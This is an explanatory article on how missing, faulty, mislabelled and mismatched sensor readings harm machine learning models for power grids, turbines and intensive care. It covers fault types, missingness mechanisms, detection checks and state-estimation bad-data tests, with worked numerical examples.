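# How missing, mislabelled and mismatched sensor data undermine machine learning in critical infrastructure

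## From sensor to prediction: where the data go wrong

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure quickly puts many people in difficulty or danger, such as electricity supply, water, heavy industry and hospitals. Operators have measured these systems for decades, and many now feed the measurements to machine learning models, programs that learn from past examples how to make predictions. The models work only from these measurements, stored as tables of numbers with times attached, and the tables differ from the physical world in several ways. Values go missing, sensors report wrong numbers, staff attach the wrong outcome or date to an event, and different plants store the same quantity in different units.

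This section focuses mainly on three applications. Power grid operators need to forecast load, the total demand for electricity, so that they can keep enough generators running. They also want to locate grid faults, such as a short circuit where a tree touches a line, from voltages and currents at nearby substations. A sensor fault, by contrast, is any difference between a recorded reading and the physical quantity it measures. In a power station or on an aircraft, a model uses temperatures, pressures and vibration from a turbine or engine to estimate how likely it is to fail in the coming weeks. In intensive care, a model uses heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and laboratory results to warn staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate within hours.

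Hospitals already use predictive AI widely, though the official counts cover more than these three applications. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI tied to their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded. Among the hospitals using it in 2023, 92% predicted inpatients' risks or how their condition would develop, which is roughly six in ten of all hospitals, and that share held steady in 2024. This category includes ordinary wards as well as intensive care.

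For energy, the EU's data portal gives a rougher figure. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, on data.europa.eu, reports that 34% of electricity and utilities companies used some form of AI in 2025, compared with 20% of companies in general. That includes text and image tools, so the share running models on sensor data is presumably much smaller. In *Data issues in industrial AI systems*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) concluded that industry has adopted AI less than is commonly thought, and attributed much of the lag to data problems. Fifteen months later, in the Carnegie Endowment study *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judged that AI was spreading through US infrastructure faster than anyone could safeguard it.

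### The path of one reading

Li and colleagues collected 82 data issues from earlier reviews and assigned them to seven stages of the data's life. A single reading, such as a gas turbine exhaust temperature of 580 °C at 14:05 on a Tuesday, can illustrate how these issues arise.

Errors can start at the transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. A thermocouple, for example, is a junction of two metals whose voltage changes with temperature. Years of heat alter the metals, so gas at the same temperature produces a slightly different voltage. In intensive care, a fluid-filled tube connects the patient's artery to a pressure transducer. If the transducer hangs 10 cm below heart level, the weight of the fluid adds about 7.5 mmHg to every reading.

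A cable or radio link carries the signal to the control room. When messages get lost on the way, some control systems repeat the last value they received, which makes a gap look like a steady temperature. A failed link often cuts off several channels at once. *Missing Data in Signal Processing & Machine Learning* (Hippert-Ferrer, Sportisse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a wearable device that loses heart rate, skin temperature and blood pressure together.

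Next comes the time stamp. One production line can have thousands of sensors, each updating within milliseconds, and Eskue and Macali (2026), in *Ensuring Data Accuracy, Completeness, and Interpretation in Advanced Manufacturing*, point out that somebody has to align all of them to the same clock. If a turbine's vibration record runs ten minutes late, the data will show vibration following heat when in fact the two rose together. Clocks can do worse than that. NERC, in its *State of Reliability* (2025), describes a grid operator that replaced a failed GPS clock, set up the time service wrongly, and lost all monitoring and control of its network. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the continent's grid.)

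A database may combine readings stored in Celsius at one plant with readings stored in Fahrenheit at its sister plant, or readings taken every second with hourly averages. Programmers also often fill in missing values with a number outside the normal range. Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, used −1 for a missing age in their experiments. In a turbine's temperature column, −1 would look like a real reading below freezing. Grid operators also load data about neighbouring networks into their own computer models. According to NERC, this has raised the risk of inaccurate data points and of wrong maps of what connects to what. It was the main contributor to ten events in 2024 in which operators lost the software that estimates the state of the grid or tests what would happen if a line failed.

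Then somebody attaches a label, the recorded outcome from which the model learns. For the turbine, it comes from a maintenance log entry such as "bearing failed, 14 March". That may be the date of the repair order, a week after the bearing began to break up, or the technician may have logged a precautionary replacement as a failure. Two hospitals may disagree about what counts as deterioration in a patient. Labels that are wrong, misdated or inconsistently defined are called label noise.

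Only now does the model receive the reading, as one cell among thousands, with none of this history attached.

### Eight ways for a sensor to be wrong

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for most of the common faults. It is a benchmark for virtual sensing, which means estimating a quantity that is hard to measure from others that are easier. The list of faults is based on older engineering catalogues, which use much the same few categories for instruments as different as thermocouples and strain gauges. In the table, x is the true value at time t and r is the recorded value.

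| Fault | What the record holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | r = x + b, with b constant | A pressure transducer hangs too low and reads 7.5 mmHg high all night |
| Drift | r = x + ct, so the error grows with time | An ageing thermocouple loses a degree a month |
| Scaling | r = ax | A current sensor with the wrong ratio setting reports 80% of every current |
| Noise | r = x + e, with a fresh random e each time | Electrical interference makes a vibration signal jitter |
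| Spike | r = x, except for isolated large jumps | A patient moves, and a heart rate of 80 shows as 190 for one reading |
| Saturation | r = L whenever x exceeds the limit L | A sensor built for 2,000 amperes shows 2,000 during a 9,000-ampere short circuit |
| Stuck value | r = the same number throughout | A frozen meter reports 412 megawatts through the evening peak |
| Dropout | no r at all | A substation's link fails and an hour of voltages never arrives |

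Drift is not always linear, and Brandt and colleagues also include a version that grows with the square of time. In practice, faults occur together, but their benchmark, like most, corrupts only one channel and leaves the rest clean.

Dropout raises a question of its own, namely why the value is absent. The simplest description of a gappy record is its completeness, the share of values present. Budach and colleagues give a small example: three input columns and four rows make twelve cells, and if two are empty the completeness is 10/12, or 5/6. But completeness leaves out the reason for the gaps, and statisticians since Donald Rubin in the 1970s have sorted the reasons by what the chance of absence depends on. These are the missingness mechanisms:

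- Values are missing completely at random when their absence depends on nothing relevant, as when a radio link loses one message in fifty regardless of content.
- Values are missing at random when their absence depends only on values that somebody did observe, as when nurses order a blood test mainly for patients whose recorded heart rate is high.
- Values are missing not at random when their absence depends on the unseen values themselves; Hippert-Ferrer and colleagues cite a sensor that stops reporting above a threshold.

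For a turbine, the most dangerous of these is the sensor that drops readings above a threshold, because it loses the hottest readings and the average of the rest is too low.

### Faults in training and faults in use

During training, an algorithm fits a model to past records, and the finished model then turns new readings into predictions. The same fault does different damage in these two phases. Budach and colleagues tested fifteen algorithms after corrupting the training data alone, the test data alone, and both.

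A model trained on faulty data learns a false rule. Suppose that load truly follows y = wx + c, where x is the temperature and w is 500 megawatts per degree, and that the weather station read b = 2 °C too high throughout the training period. The model still fits the data very well, because the constant term absorbs the bias and the model learns y = wr + (c − wb), where r is the station's reading. The bias does no harm to the forecasts as long as it stays the same. Once a technician recalibrates the station, the readings are correct but every forecast is wb, or 1,000 megawatts, too low.

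When a straight line is fitted to one input, random error in that input's training data shrinks the estimated slope by the factor var(x) / (var(x) + var(e)), where x is the true input and e is the error. If a model predicts demand from temperature and the errors vary as much as the temperature does, it estimates half the true effect of heat on demand, and more data of the same kind will not correct this.

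When a fault occurs during use, the rule the model has learned may be sound, but the inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so there is no reason to expect the rule to hold. Brandt and colleagues show this with a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist-worn device. They added a constant offset to one of its six input channels, the blood volume pulse, and the estimates went badly wrong. In principle, the model could have used the five good channels to compensate for the bad one. Ordinary training on clean data does not encourage this, because relying heavily on the most informative channel works well when the data are clean.

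Developers can take their time cleaning historical sensor data, using maintenance logs and knowledge of what happened later. When faulty data reach a deployed model, however, it may have to make a prediction within a second.

### Scoring a model

How much a fault hurts depends on the measure. Three are common.

Mean squared error suits forecasts of a quantity. Suppose a model forecasts load over three hours as 50, 52 and 55 gigawatts, and the true loads are 51, 52 and 52. The errors are −1, 0 and 3, and the mean of their squares (1, 0 and 9) is about 3.3. The square root of that mean, about 1.8 gigawatts, is in the same units as the load. This is the root mean squared error that Brandt and colleagues use. Squaring makes the one large miss account for nine-tenths of the total, which is reasonable on a grid, where one big shortfall is worse than several small ones.

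AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients deteriorated, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three did not, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who deteriorated with each who did not gives six pairs. The model ranks all of them correctly except one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

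Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them should deteriorate; if only 5 do, the model overstates the risk fourfold. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score in the example above leaves the AUROC at 0.83. Sensor bias can have this effect. If all the blood-pressure readings on a unit are too high, every risk comes out too low but the order of the patients may hardly change, so anyone checking only the AUROC will miss the error.

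### Rare failures, quiet errors

Pendleton and colleagues note that when a model fails at a bank, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, but when an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, the power may go out. Reliable alarms are also harder to achieve at a utility because the events that matter are rare. Suppose one turbine-day in a thousand precedes a failure, and a model catches 90% of those days while raising a false alarm on 5% of the others. Over 100,000 turbine-days, it catches 90 of 100 and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than two alarms in a hundred are real. Engineers soon learn to ignore such a model. A model that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss every failure.

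A few failures can account for much of the running time that plants lose. The *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* from Texas RE, which oversees the reliability of the Texas grid, reports that the forced outage rate of coal plants (roughly, the share of needed running time lost to unplanned failures) rose from 12.5% in 2024 to 24.1% in 2025. Part of the rise came from two units, one out for fifteen months in a row and the other for twelve. When two machines account for so much of the lost time in a training set, the model has few failures to learn from, and a wrong label or a missing week of data from either machine has a large effect on it.

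Sensor faults are worse than most software errors because many of them look like good data. Brandt and colleagues note that corrupted readings can stay inside the valid physical range and still mislead systematically. The usual crude check flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. If heart rates on a unit average 80 with a standard deviation of 12, the check passes everything from 44 to 116, so it accepts a reading of 105 from a sensor that reads 25 beats too high when the true rate is 80. A misplaced pressure transducer is worse because it can hide a reading that should cause concern. A mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg is worryingly low, and clinicians commonly aim for at least 65, but with the transducer 10 cm too low the screen shows 67.5. The alarm does not sound, and a model fed from the same line receives the same falsely reassuring value.

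### How common are the faults?

Grid operators publish the best figures on missing data. Texas RE puts the availability of telemetry, the stream of remote measurements reaching the control room, at about 96% in 2025. The state estimator is the program that calculates voltages and flows across the whole network from overlapping measurements. At the points most critical to it, availability was 92.4%, so on average about one critical reading in thirteen was unavailable. The estimator still reached a solution more than 99.98% of the time, because the laws of circuits tie the measurements together. A machine learning model using the same feed has only whatever redundancy it happened to learn in training.

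Outages of entire control systems are much rarer. NERC counted 42 events affecting these systems across North America in 2024, up from 33 the year before, and 27 of them were a complete loss of monitoring or control. No customers lost power as a result. Over 2020–2024 the average outage lasted 77 minutes and the systems were available 99.992% of the time. So the typical gap in grid data is a few scattered points missing while the rest of the system keeps running, which is harder to notice than a full outage.

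Household meters, a source for local load forecasts, have more gaps. *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026), an official bulletin, reports that 92% of the 39 million smart meters run by large suppliers were working in smart mode, leaving about three million that were not. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, defines smart mode in *Smart meter performance* as sending readings to the supplier automatically. In June 2026 its figure for E (Gas and Electricity) was 98.1%, while British Gas had risen to 91.7% from 83.7% two years earlier. A model trained on British Gas readings from 2024 would therefore receive data from a different set of meters in 2026. This is missingness shift, a change in which values are missing, or why, between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

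For factories the evidence is weaker. Eskue and Macali cite a 2024 survey of 500 manufacturing leaders in which 98% reported trouble with data, but the survey gives no rate of faults per sensor or per hour. Chang and colleagues asked about hospitals' use and evaluation of predictive models and who is accountable for them, but their study doesn't show how often the readings behind the predictions are wrong.

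The grid and meter figures are also incomplete, since they mostly count readings that failed to arrive. A thermometer that reads three degrees too high but reports on time every minute counts as fully available.

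## Finding outliers, drift and stuck sensors

Somebody has to examine the values themselves to find a thermometer that reads three degrees too high. Bad readings can be common. Many substations now have phasor measurement units (PMUs), which measure voltage and current against a shared clock. *Cost-Effective Bad Synchrophasor Data Detection*, a 2020 paper, cites estimates that 10–30% of PMU measurements were bad in China, and 10–17% at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid.

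Engineers usually start with the simplest checks, which need only one channel and a few limits, then move on to checks that need more sensors or a model.

| Check | What it needs | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical range | Limits for the sensor and the quantity | Wild spikes, codes such as −1, some unit errors | Any wrong value inside the limits |
| Rate of change | The fastest plausible change | Spikes, sudden steps in bias | Drift, and bias present from the start |
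| Unchanging values | A run of consecutive readings | Stuck values, repeated messages, saturation | Anything that still moves |
| Another sensor | A duplicate or a neighbour | Bias, drift, scaling or noise in one of them | Faults that both share |
| Model residual | Equations, or a model trained on healthy data | The same, without a duplicate sensor | Small errors, and errors that fit the model |

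### Checks on one channel

NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather, publishes a checklist for testing data from ocean instruments. It requires a range test and a climatology test, which narrows the range to what is normal for the season, and strongly recommends tests for spikes, rate of change and flat lines. Seasonal limits can catch errors that fall within the wider year-round range. For example, a river temperature of 25 °C may be normal in July but plainly wrong in January.

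A rate-of-change check catches jumps that the physical process could not have made. It misses slow drift, since a thermocouple reading that falls by a degree a month changes by only about 0.00002 degrees a minute. River sensors drift this way when algae and other growth cover the probe, which *A framework for automated anomaly detection in high frequency water-quality data* (2018) lists as a cause of error.

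A working sensor's readings jitter, so it rarely records the same number many times in a row. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, treats a channel as stuck after six identical values. The opposite check compares the jitter of the last 40 readings with its usual level to catch a sensor that has become noisy. The six-value rule is unreliable for a sensor that reports only whole degrees, because rounding can hide the jitter, so Klymenko's program switches the rule off for such channels. The program found 99.6% of the stuck values in simulated data, but 62.5% when he inserted faults into signals recorded on a real test rig, where two of the eight channels were this coarse.

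A check for drift has to take past readings into account, and the usual choice is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It takes each reading's deviation from the expected value in standard deviations, z, subtracts an allowance k, and keeps a running total that never falls below zero: g = max(0, g + z − k). Klymenko uses k = 0.5 and raises the alarm when g passes 8. A lasting upward shift of one standard deviation adds about 0.5 per reading, so it triggers the alarm after roughly 16 readings. A plain three-sigma limit would flag only about 2% of those readings. Klymenko's program updates the expected value as it goes, so if the drift is slow enough, the expected value follows it, z stays small and the check can miss the drift.

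The more channels are tested, the less sensitive each of these checks can be. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the example of 100,000 channels tested once a second, or 8.64 billion tests a day. Limiting chance alarms to one every ten days requires a threshold of about 6.8 standard deviations. A sensor that has shifted by three standard deviations would then trigger an alarm only about once every 13,000 readings, or nearly four hours. The paper therefore recommends layering hard limits for immediate safety, persistence and rate-of-change checks to protect components, and comparisons across many sensors for diagnosis.

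### Comparing one sensor with another

A drifting sensor cannot be told apart from a real trend using a single channel. Klymenko proves this by treating the record as the true value plus bias plus noise. Adding the same slow ramp to either the true value or the bias gives exactly the same record, so no test on that record can do better than chance. The one exception is a ramp or step too fast for the process to produce. His simulations agree with the proof. With one channel, the program attributed only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts it detected to the instrument and 176 to the process. With a second channel that measured how fast the quantity was changing, it attributed 198 of 213 to the instrument.

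An explosion at an oil depot north of London in December 2005 shows the danger of not checking a sensor's readings against other data. *Buncefield*, by Britain's regulators for major accident hazards (the COMAH Competent Authority), reports that the level gauge on a tank stuck at 03:05 while the tank was filling with petrol. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. All three of its alarms were set at levels above the stuck reading, so none could sound, and a separate high-level switch was also out of action. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. The vapour cloud exploded soon after 06:00, injuring more than 40 people.

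A flat-line check alone would have struggled to detect this fault, because the level is also flat in a tank that nobody is filling. The sign of the fault was that the level reading stayed constant while petrol flowed in, at 550 cubic metres an hour for most of that time. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. The depot had not upgraded, and its supervisors could not see the flow rate on that pipeline.

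Automatic control makes sensor bias harder to see. Suppose a room thermostat reads 2 °C too high. The controller cools the room until the reading matches the target, so the temperature record looks correct while the room is 2 °C too cold. Signs of the fault appear in other measurements, such as a heating valve that is open less than expected for the weather. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites work on heating and ventilation systems in which the control loop masks a bias fault or spreads its signs to other measurements in this way.

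### Bad data in power grid state estimation

Power engineers have made this kind of comparison a standard procedure. The state estimator has n unknowns, which are the voltage and phase angle at every node of the network, except for one angle that serves as the reference. A grid of 118 nodes therefore has 2 × 118 − 1 = 235 unknowns. Operators take m measurements, where m is larger than n, and the surplus m − n, called the degrees of freedom, makes bad data detectable.

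Weighted least squares picks the state x that minimises

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value that circuit laws predict for it in state x, and σᵢ is the meter's standard deviation. The difference zᵢ − hᵢ(x) is the residual. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight.

Three meters on one line might read 100, 101 and 130 MW, each with a standard deviation of 2 MW. Because the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate of the flow is their average, 110.3 MW, which is more than 9 MW from every reading.

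| Meter | Reading (MW) | Residual (MW) | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −10.3 | −6.3 |
| B | 101 | −9.3 | −5.7 |
| C | 130 | 19.7 | 12.0 |

The chi-square test checks whether the residuals as a whole are too large for ordinary noise. The squared residuals add up to 580.7, and dividing by 2² gives J ≈ 145. If the meters have only normally distributed noise, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, here 3 − 1 = 2, and exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. The value here is far above that, so something is wrong. The operator chooses the 5% false-alarm rate, as *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) sets out. An estimator that runs every five minutes makes 288 runs a day and would raise about 14 false alarms at this setting. Raising the threshold to 9.21, the 99% point,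 cuts that to about three.

To find the faulty meter, which J does not identify, the estimator divides each residual by that residual's standard deviation. This is less than the meter's own standard deviation of 2 MW, because each meter pulls the estimate towards its own reading. With three equal meters it is 2 × √(1 − 1/3) = 1.63 MW, and dividing by it gives the last column of the table. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) uses a common cut-off of 3. All three meters fail it, although two of them are working correctly.

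*A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (Ibargüengoytia, Sucar and Vadera, 2013) calls these "apparent" faults. One bad sensor distorts the values expected of the others, and in the paper's power-plant example a single real fault made many sensors look suspect. The usual remedy is to remove only the meter with the largest normalised residual and estimate again, as the open-source program described in *JuliaGrid* (2025) does. Without meter C, the estimate is 100.5 MW and J falls to 0.125, below the threshold of 3.84 for the one remaining degree of freedom. *JuliaGrid* also offers an estimator that minimises the sum of absolute residuals. In this example it would return the middle reading, 101 MW, without removing any meter, but it often takes more computing on a large grid.

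Now suppose the true flow is 100 MW and all three meters take their signal from one wrongly configured transformer, which adds 30 MW to each reading. They read 130, 131 and 129. The estimate is 130 MW, the residuals are 0, 1 and −1, and J is 0.5. The readings pass the test comfortably even though the estimate is 30% too high, because adding the same number to every reading shifts the average by that number and leaves the residuals unchanged.

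If only two of the meters share the bias, the result is arguably worse. Readings of 100, 130 and 130 average 120, and J is 150, so the alarm sounds. But the correct meter has the largest normalised residual, −12.2, so the procedure discards it and estimates 130 MW with a perfect fit.

The meters on a real network measure different things, so an error stays hidden only if the readings still obey the laws of circuits. Random faults seldom meet this condition, but an attacker who knows the network can choose false readings that do. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) extends the argument to any detector that looks for inconsistency between measurements, including neural networks that score inputs by reconstruction error.

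A large residual may also come from an error in the model when the meters are fine. On 14 August 2003, the day of the North American blackout, the state estimator at the Midwest's grid coordinator returned a solution with a high mismatch because its network model did not show that a line had gone out. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on. Then a second unrecorded line outage kept the estimator from solving. The estimator returned to full automatic operation two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

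Machine learning versions of the estimator do not automatically have this protection. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) tested a neural network on a simulated 118-node grid. The network's errors rose considerably when 10% to 50% of its inputs were corrupted, but stayed low when a statistical test detected and corrected the bad inputs first.

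### Residuals from other models

Few plants have equations as reliable as those of a power grid, so engineers often learn the relationships between sensor channels from data. They train a normal-behaviour model on records from healthy machines to predict each channel from the others. When a reading departs from its prediction, either the machine or the sensor has a problem.

In *Sensor-error-robust normal-behavior modeling for wind turbine drive train failure prediction*, Chesterman, Nowé and Helsen (2026) used about 1,000 turbine-years of data from 136 offshore turbines, including real sensor failures. They note that one distorted input can spread errors through the whole normal-behavior model. Because sensor faults on turbines often last a long time, predictions can be invalid for months.

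Some faults leave very small residuals. *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026) used a physical model to look for nine faults inserted into a simulated wind farm. The detector raised false alarms on about 0.08% of readings. It detected a stuck blade-angle sensor within 0.7 seconds and a drifting one within 0.1 seconds, but it missed three faults, all of them scaling errors of 5% or 10%. A scaling error is proportional to the reading, so it nearly vanishes when the reading is close to zero. An earlier detector that compared the blades' angles with one another found one of the three about 12 seconds after the fault began.

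Learned models show the same weakness. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) reports that, in a test on simulated jet engines, cross-sensor predictions detected 36.9% of the rows with an active drift or step fault and raised false alarms on 5.1% of the healthy rows. Many of the missed rows came early in a drift, when the error was still tiny.

### When the outlier is the event

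All these checks look for abnormal readings, which are also what the model needs to detect. A bearing about to seize runs hot, and a patient going into shock has a blood pressure that would look like an error in anyone else. If the cleaning step deletes such readings, the training data lack the worst moments, and the deleted values are missing not at random.

Published medical models give several examples of how easily this can happen:

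- *AutoScore*, a tool that builds risk scores for death in hospital, treated vital signs and laboratory values beyond "the normal range" as outliers and replaced them with the median. If that phrase means the clinically normal range, then the tool swapped the readings of the sickest patients for those of a typical one. It may only mean the plausible range.
- *Association of Fluid Management With Mortality of Sepsis Patients* removed 133 of 1,934 patients (6.9%) because their fluid intake or output was extreme. The study was about how fluids affect survival.
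- *Pan‐Immune‐Inflammation Value for Mortality Risk Stratification in Critically Ill Patients* dropped the top 1% of values of the very marker whose link with death it was testing.
- *Identification and Prediction of Clinical Phenotypes in Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19* accepted pulse rates between 30 and 250 and blanked the rest. That removes a detached electrode, and also a heart that has nearly stopped.

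Other teams have tried to keep extreme values. *Machine Learning Prediction of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia From Electronic Health Records* deleted only values incompatible with life for a few key measurements, such as a blood pH below 6.8 or above 7.8. It kept the remaining outliers and gave the model an extra input marking them as possible severe cases. The usual box-plot rule flags values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the 25th percentile or above the 75th. *Dynamic prognostic prediction in sepsis using longitudinal blood gas trajectories* loosened this rule by using the 20th and 80th percentiles instead. With the same multiplier, that cuts the share of good readings flagged in normally distributed data from about 0.7% to 0.08%. For blood oxygen, which ventilators and oxygen therapy alter, the study checked only that values were plausible.

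Keeping the extreme readings avoids the worst damage, but we still need to work out which are real. The best rules for this use the shape of the event. Talagala, Hyndman and colleagues (2019) studied turbidity, or cloudiness, in two rivers that flow towards the Great Barrier Reef in *A feature-based framework for detecting technical outliers in water-quality data*. A storm makes turbidity jump and then fall slowly as the mud settles, while a sensor error jumps and comes straight back. So they looked only at how fast the value falls, using the logarithm of each reading divided by the one before. If a sensor error takes turbidity from 10 to 200 and back to 10, the drop gives ln(10/200) = −3.0, while a fall from 200 to 180 after a storm gives only −0.1. The rule flags the sensor error but not the storm, although the flag can land on the reading next to the faulty one.

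Klymenko's rules sort each departure into one of three causes:

- A fault in the data path, if values are missing or out of range, exactly repeat an earlier stretch, or spike briefly without any lasting change in level.
- A fault in the instrument, if the value is stuck or saturated, the noise has grown, or the level jumped faster than the process can move.
- A change in the process, if the level moved at a plausible rate and then settled.

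If there is only one channel and the level is still moving after 240 readings, the program returns "undetermined". The program relies heavily on its limit on plausible speed. Removing that limit cut the share of sudden bias steps correctly attributed to the instrument from 99.1% to zero.

Maintenance records can resolve cases where the sensor data alone are ambiguous. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) tracked slow declines in the performance of Vestas wind turbines. Vestas sometimes recalibrates the recording system, which shifted the readings in ways that could be mistaken for a change in the turbine. For one turbine, the study treated the decline as real after finding no sign of recalibration in its blade-load signal. In marine monitoring, the Canadian research centre CMAR separates "Suspect" readings from those "Of Interest" in its *QC Overview*, and asks users to inspect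 both before discarding anything.

Chesterman and colleagues used a cruder method to keep machine failures out of the definition of normal. They treated any stoppage longer than seven days as a major failure and excluded the 90 days before it from the training data. They also used thresholds set by experts to remove sensor errors from the training data, but left such errors in the test data.

### How well this works on recorded faults

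Most of the detection rates above come from faults that researchers inserted. There is little evidence on faults that occurred naturally, and nearly all the good numbers come from medicine.

The most careful study is probably *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine* (Pasma, Wesselink and colleagues, 2020). Two trained observers sat in on 88 operations and noted every disturbance of the blood pressure signal as it happened. Of the 5,711 readings stored, one per minute, 118 (2.1%) were based on more than half a minute of disturbed signal. A researcher then reviewed the stored readings using the patients' full records, but not the observers' notes, and marked 124 as false. Only 38 of these were among the 118, so the researcher found 32% of the real artefacts, and 69% of the readings marked as false were sound.

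Sensors at the wrong height caused 37 of the 118 artefacts, and the researcher spotted 20 of those. Sensor trouble or patient movement caused 23, and the researcher spotted three. The study also trained three kinds of algorithm to recognise artefacts, and their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.05 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An anaesthetist in the room does much better because they can tell that a flat heart trace next to a normal blood pressure means a loose electrode, but that context is lost once the data are stored.

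Algorithms do better when they can check one signal against another. The review *Artifact management methodologies for arterial blood pressure signals* describes an intensive care method that checks blood pressure against the heart's electrical signal. It rejected 98.2% of false alarms and only 0.2% of real ones. The method's developers decided which alarms were false, which may have made the results look better than they were.

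Fault detectors can be much less accurate on recorded faults than on artificially inserted ones. *ADARRI*, a study of false heartbeats in intensive-care recordings, tested an older method that had passed 99% of good beats in healthy volunteers with simulated artefacts. On real patients it passed 78%. The study's new algorithm caught every false beat and passed 99% of good ones, but when it judged whole stretches of recording, it passed only 75% of the clean ones. *Integrating Physiological Data Artifacts Detection With Clinical Decision Support Systems* draws on a review of more than 80 artefact-detection algorithms. Developers had designed most of them for one type of patient and checked them on one model of monitor. Hardly anyone had evaluated them in real time, and they were not in clinical use.

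Less evidence comes from industry. Talagala and colleagues had water experts label the errors in a year of data from each river. They reported very low false detection rates for sudden spikes, drops and shifts, but did not try to detect slow drift. Klymenko ran his program on recordings from a laboratory water-circulation rig in which the experimenters had disturbed valves and pumps. It detected 32 of 33 disturbances but raised 46 false alarms an hour. A simple check that flagged readings more than four standard deviations from the recent average detected all 33, with 11 false alarms an hour. Most of the false alarms coincided with real changes in the rig that the benchmark's labels omit. The test also provides little evidence about detecting sensor faults, because the labels mark disturbances to the process.

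Detection results from simulators are a poor guide to performance in real plants. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) tested the same detectors on a simulated process and a real one at a fixed false-alarm budget, using disturbances an attacker might create. Detection rates on the simulator did not carry over to the plant, where the neural networks did worst.

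## Finding out why readings are missing

The checks described so far work on readings that exist. When a reading is missing, the model builder has to decide what the blank stands for, which depends on why the reading never arrived.

Suppose a machine heats up over five hours, through 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 °C, but its temperature sensor fails at 90 and 100. The mean of the recorded values is 70 °C, while the true mean is 80 °C. A common quick fix is to fill each blank with the mean of the recorded values, which puts 70 °C into the two hottest hours. This also makes the machine's temperature look steadier than it was, reducing the standard deviation from 14.1 to 6.3 °C.

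Suppose that cooling this machine takes 5 kW per degree, so the power meter reads 300, 350, 400, 450 and 500 kW. A straight line fitted to the filled-in temperatures has the right slope, 5 kW per degree, but every prediction is 50 kW too high, because the hours that used 450 and 500 kW are now recorded as 70 °C. Deleting those two hours would have given the true line, since the other three points lie exactly on it. This works only because the true relationship is straight. If the bearings start to break up above 85 °C, the remaining data contain no hour in which that happened.

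### How each mechanism misleads a model

If a radio link had lost two of the five readings by chance, the values would be missing completely at random. The recorded mean might then be 70 °C or 90 °C in one week, but over many weeks it would average 80 °C. Such gaps make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, and more data will reduce the noise.

Values missing at random bias the estimate, but an analyst can correct for this. Suppose the machine spends half its hours at low load, averaging 70 °C, and half at high load, averaging 90 °C. The sensor records every low-load hour, but vibration shakes its connector loose in half of the high-load hours. The recorded mean is 76.7 °C. The load meter never fails, so an analyst can count each recorded high-load reading twice, once for itself and once for a lost one, which brings the mean back to 80 °C. This method, called inverse probability weighting,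 weights each reading by one divided by its probability of being recorded. It requires that the lost high-load readings resemble the recorded ones, and that the sensor records at least some high-load readings.

The sensor that fails at 90 °C meets neither condition. Its values are missing not at random, and it records no hot hours that could be counted twice.

Whether a developer can correct for missing readings sometimes depends on what the other sensors recorded. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with a video camera and lidar, a laser distance sensor. If the lidar fails in extreme weather, the video may show the cause, but it would not if the cause were temperature. In both cases, a developer who keeps only complete records discards the data from extreme conditions.

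Missing readings can also make one of two equally useful sensors look better than the other. Choi and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with two on-off inputs and an outcome that occurred only when both were on. Either input alone predicted the outcome about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.84. They then removed the second input and the outcome from about half the cases, with a probability that depended on the first input. In the complete cases, the first input's AUROC was 0.66 and the second's was 0.93. An engineer choosing between two sensors on this evidence would overrate the second, and could buy the wrong one or pay too much for it. Inverse probability weighting brought the AUROCs back to 0.83 and 0.85.

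### Do sensors fail when conditions are worst?

There is less direct evidence than one might expect that heat and vibration cause missing readings, although the link is plausible because both damage instruments. A July 2026 study of fusion experiments is a good example of this limited evidence.

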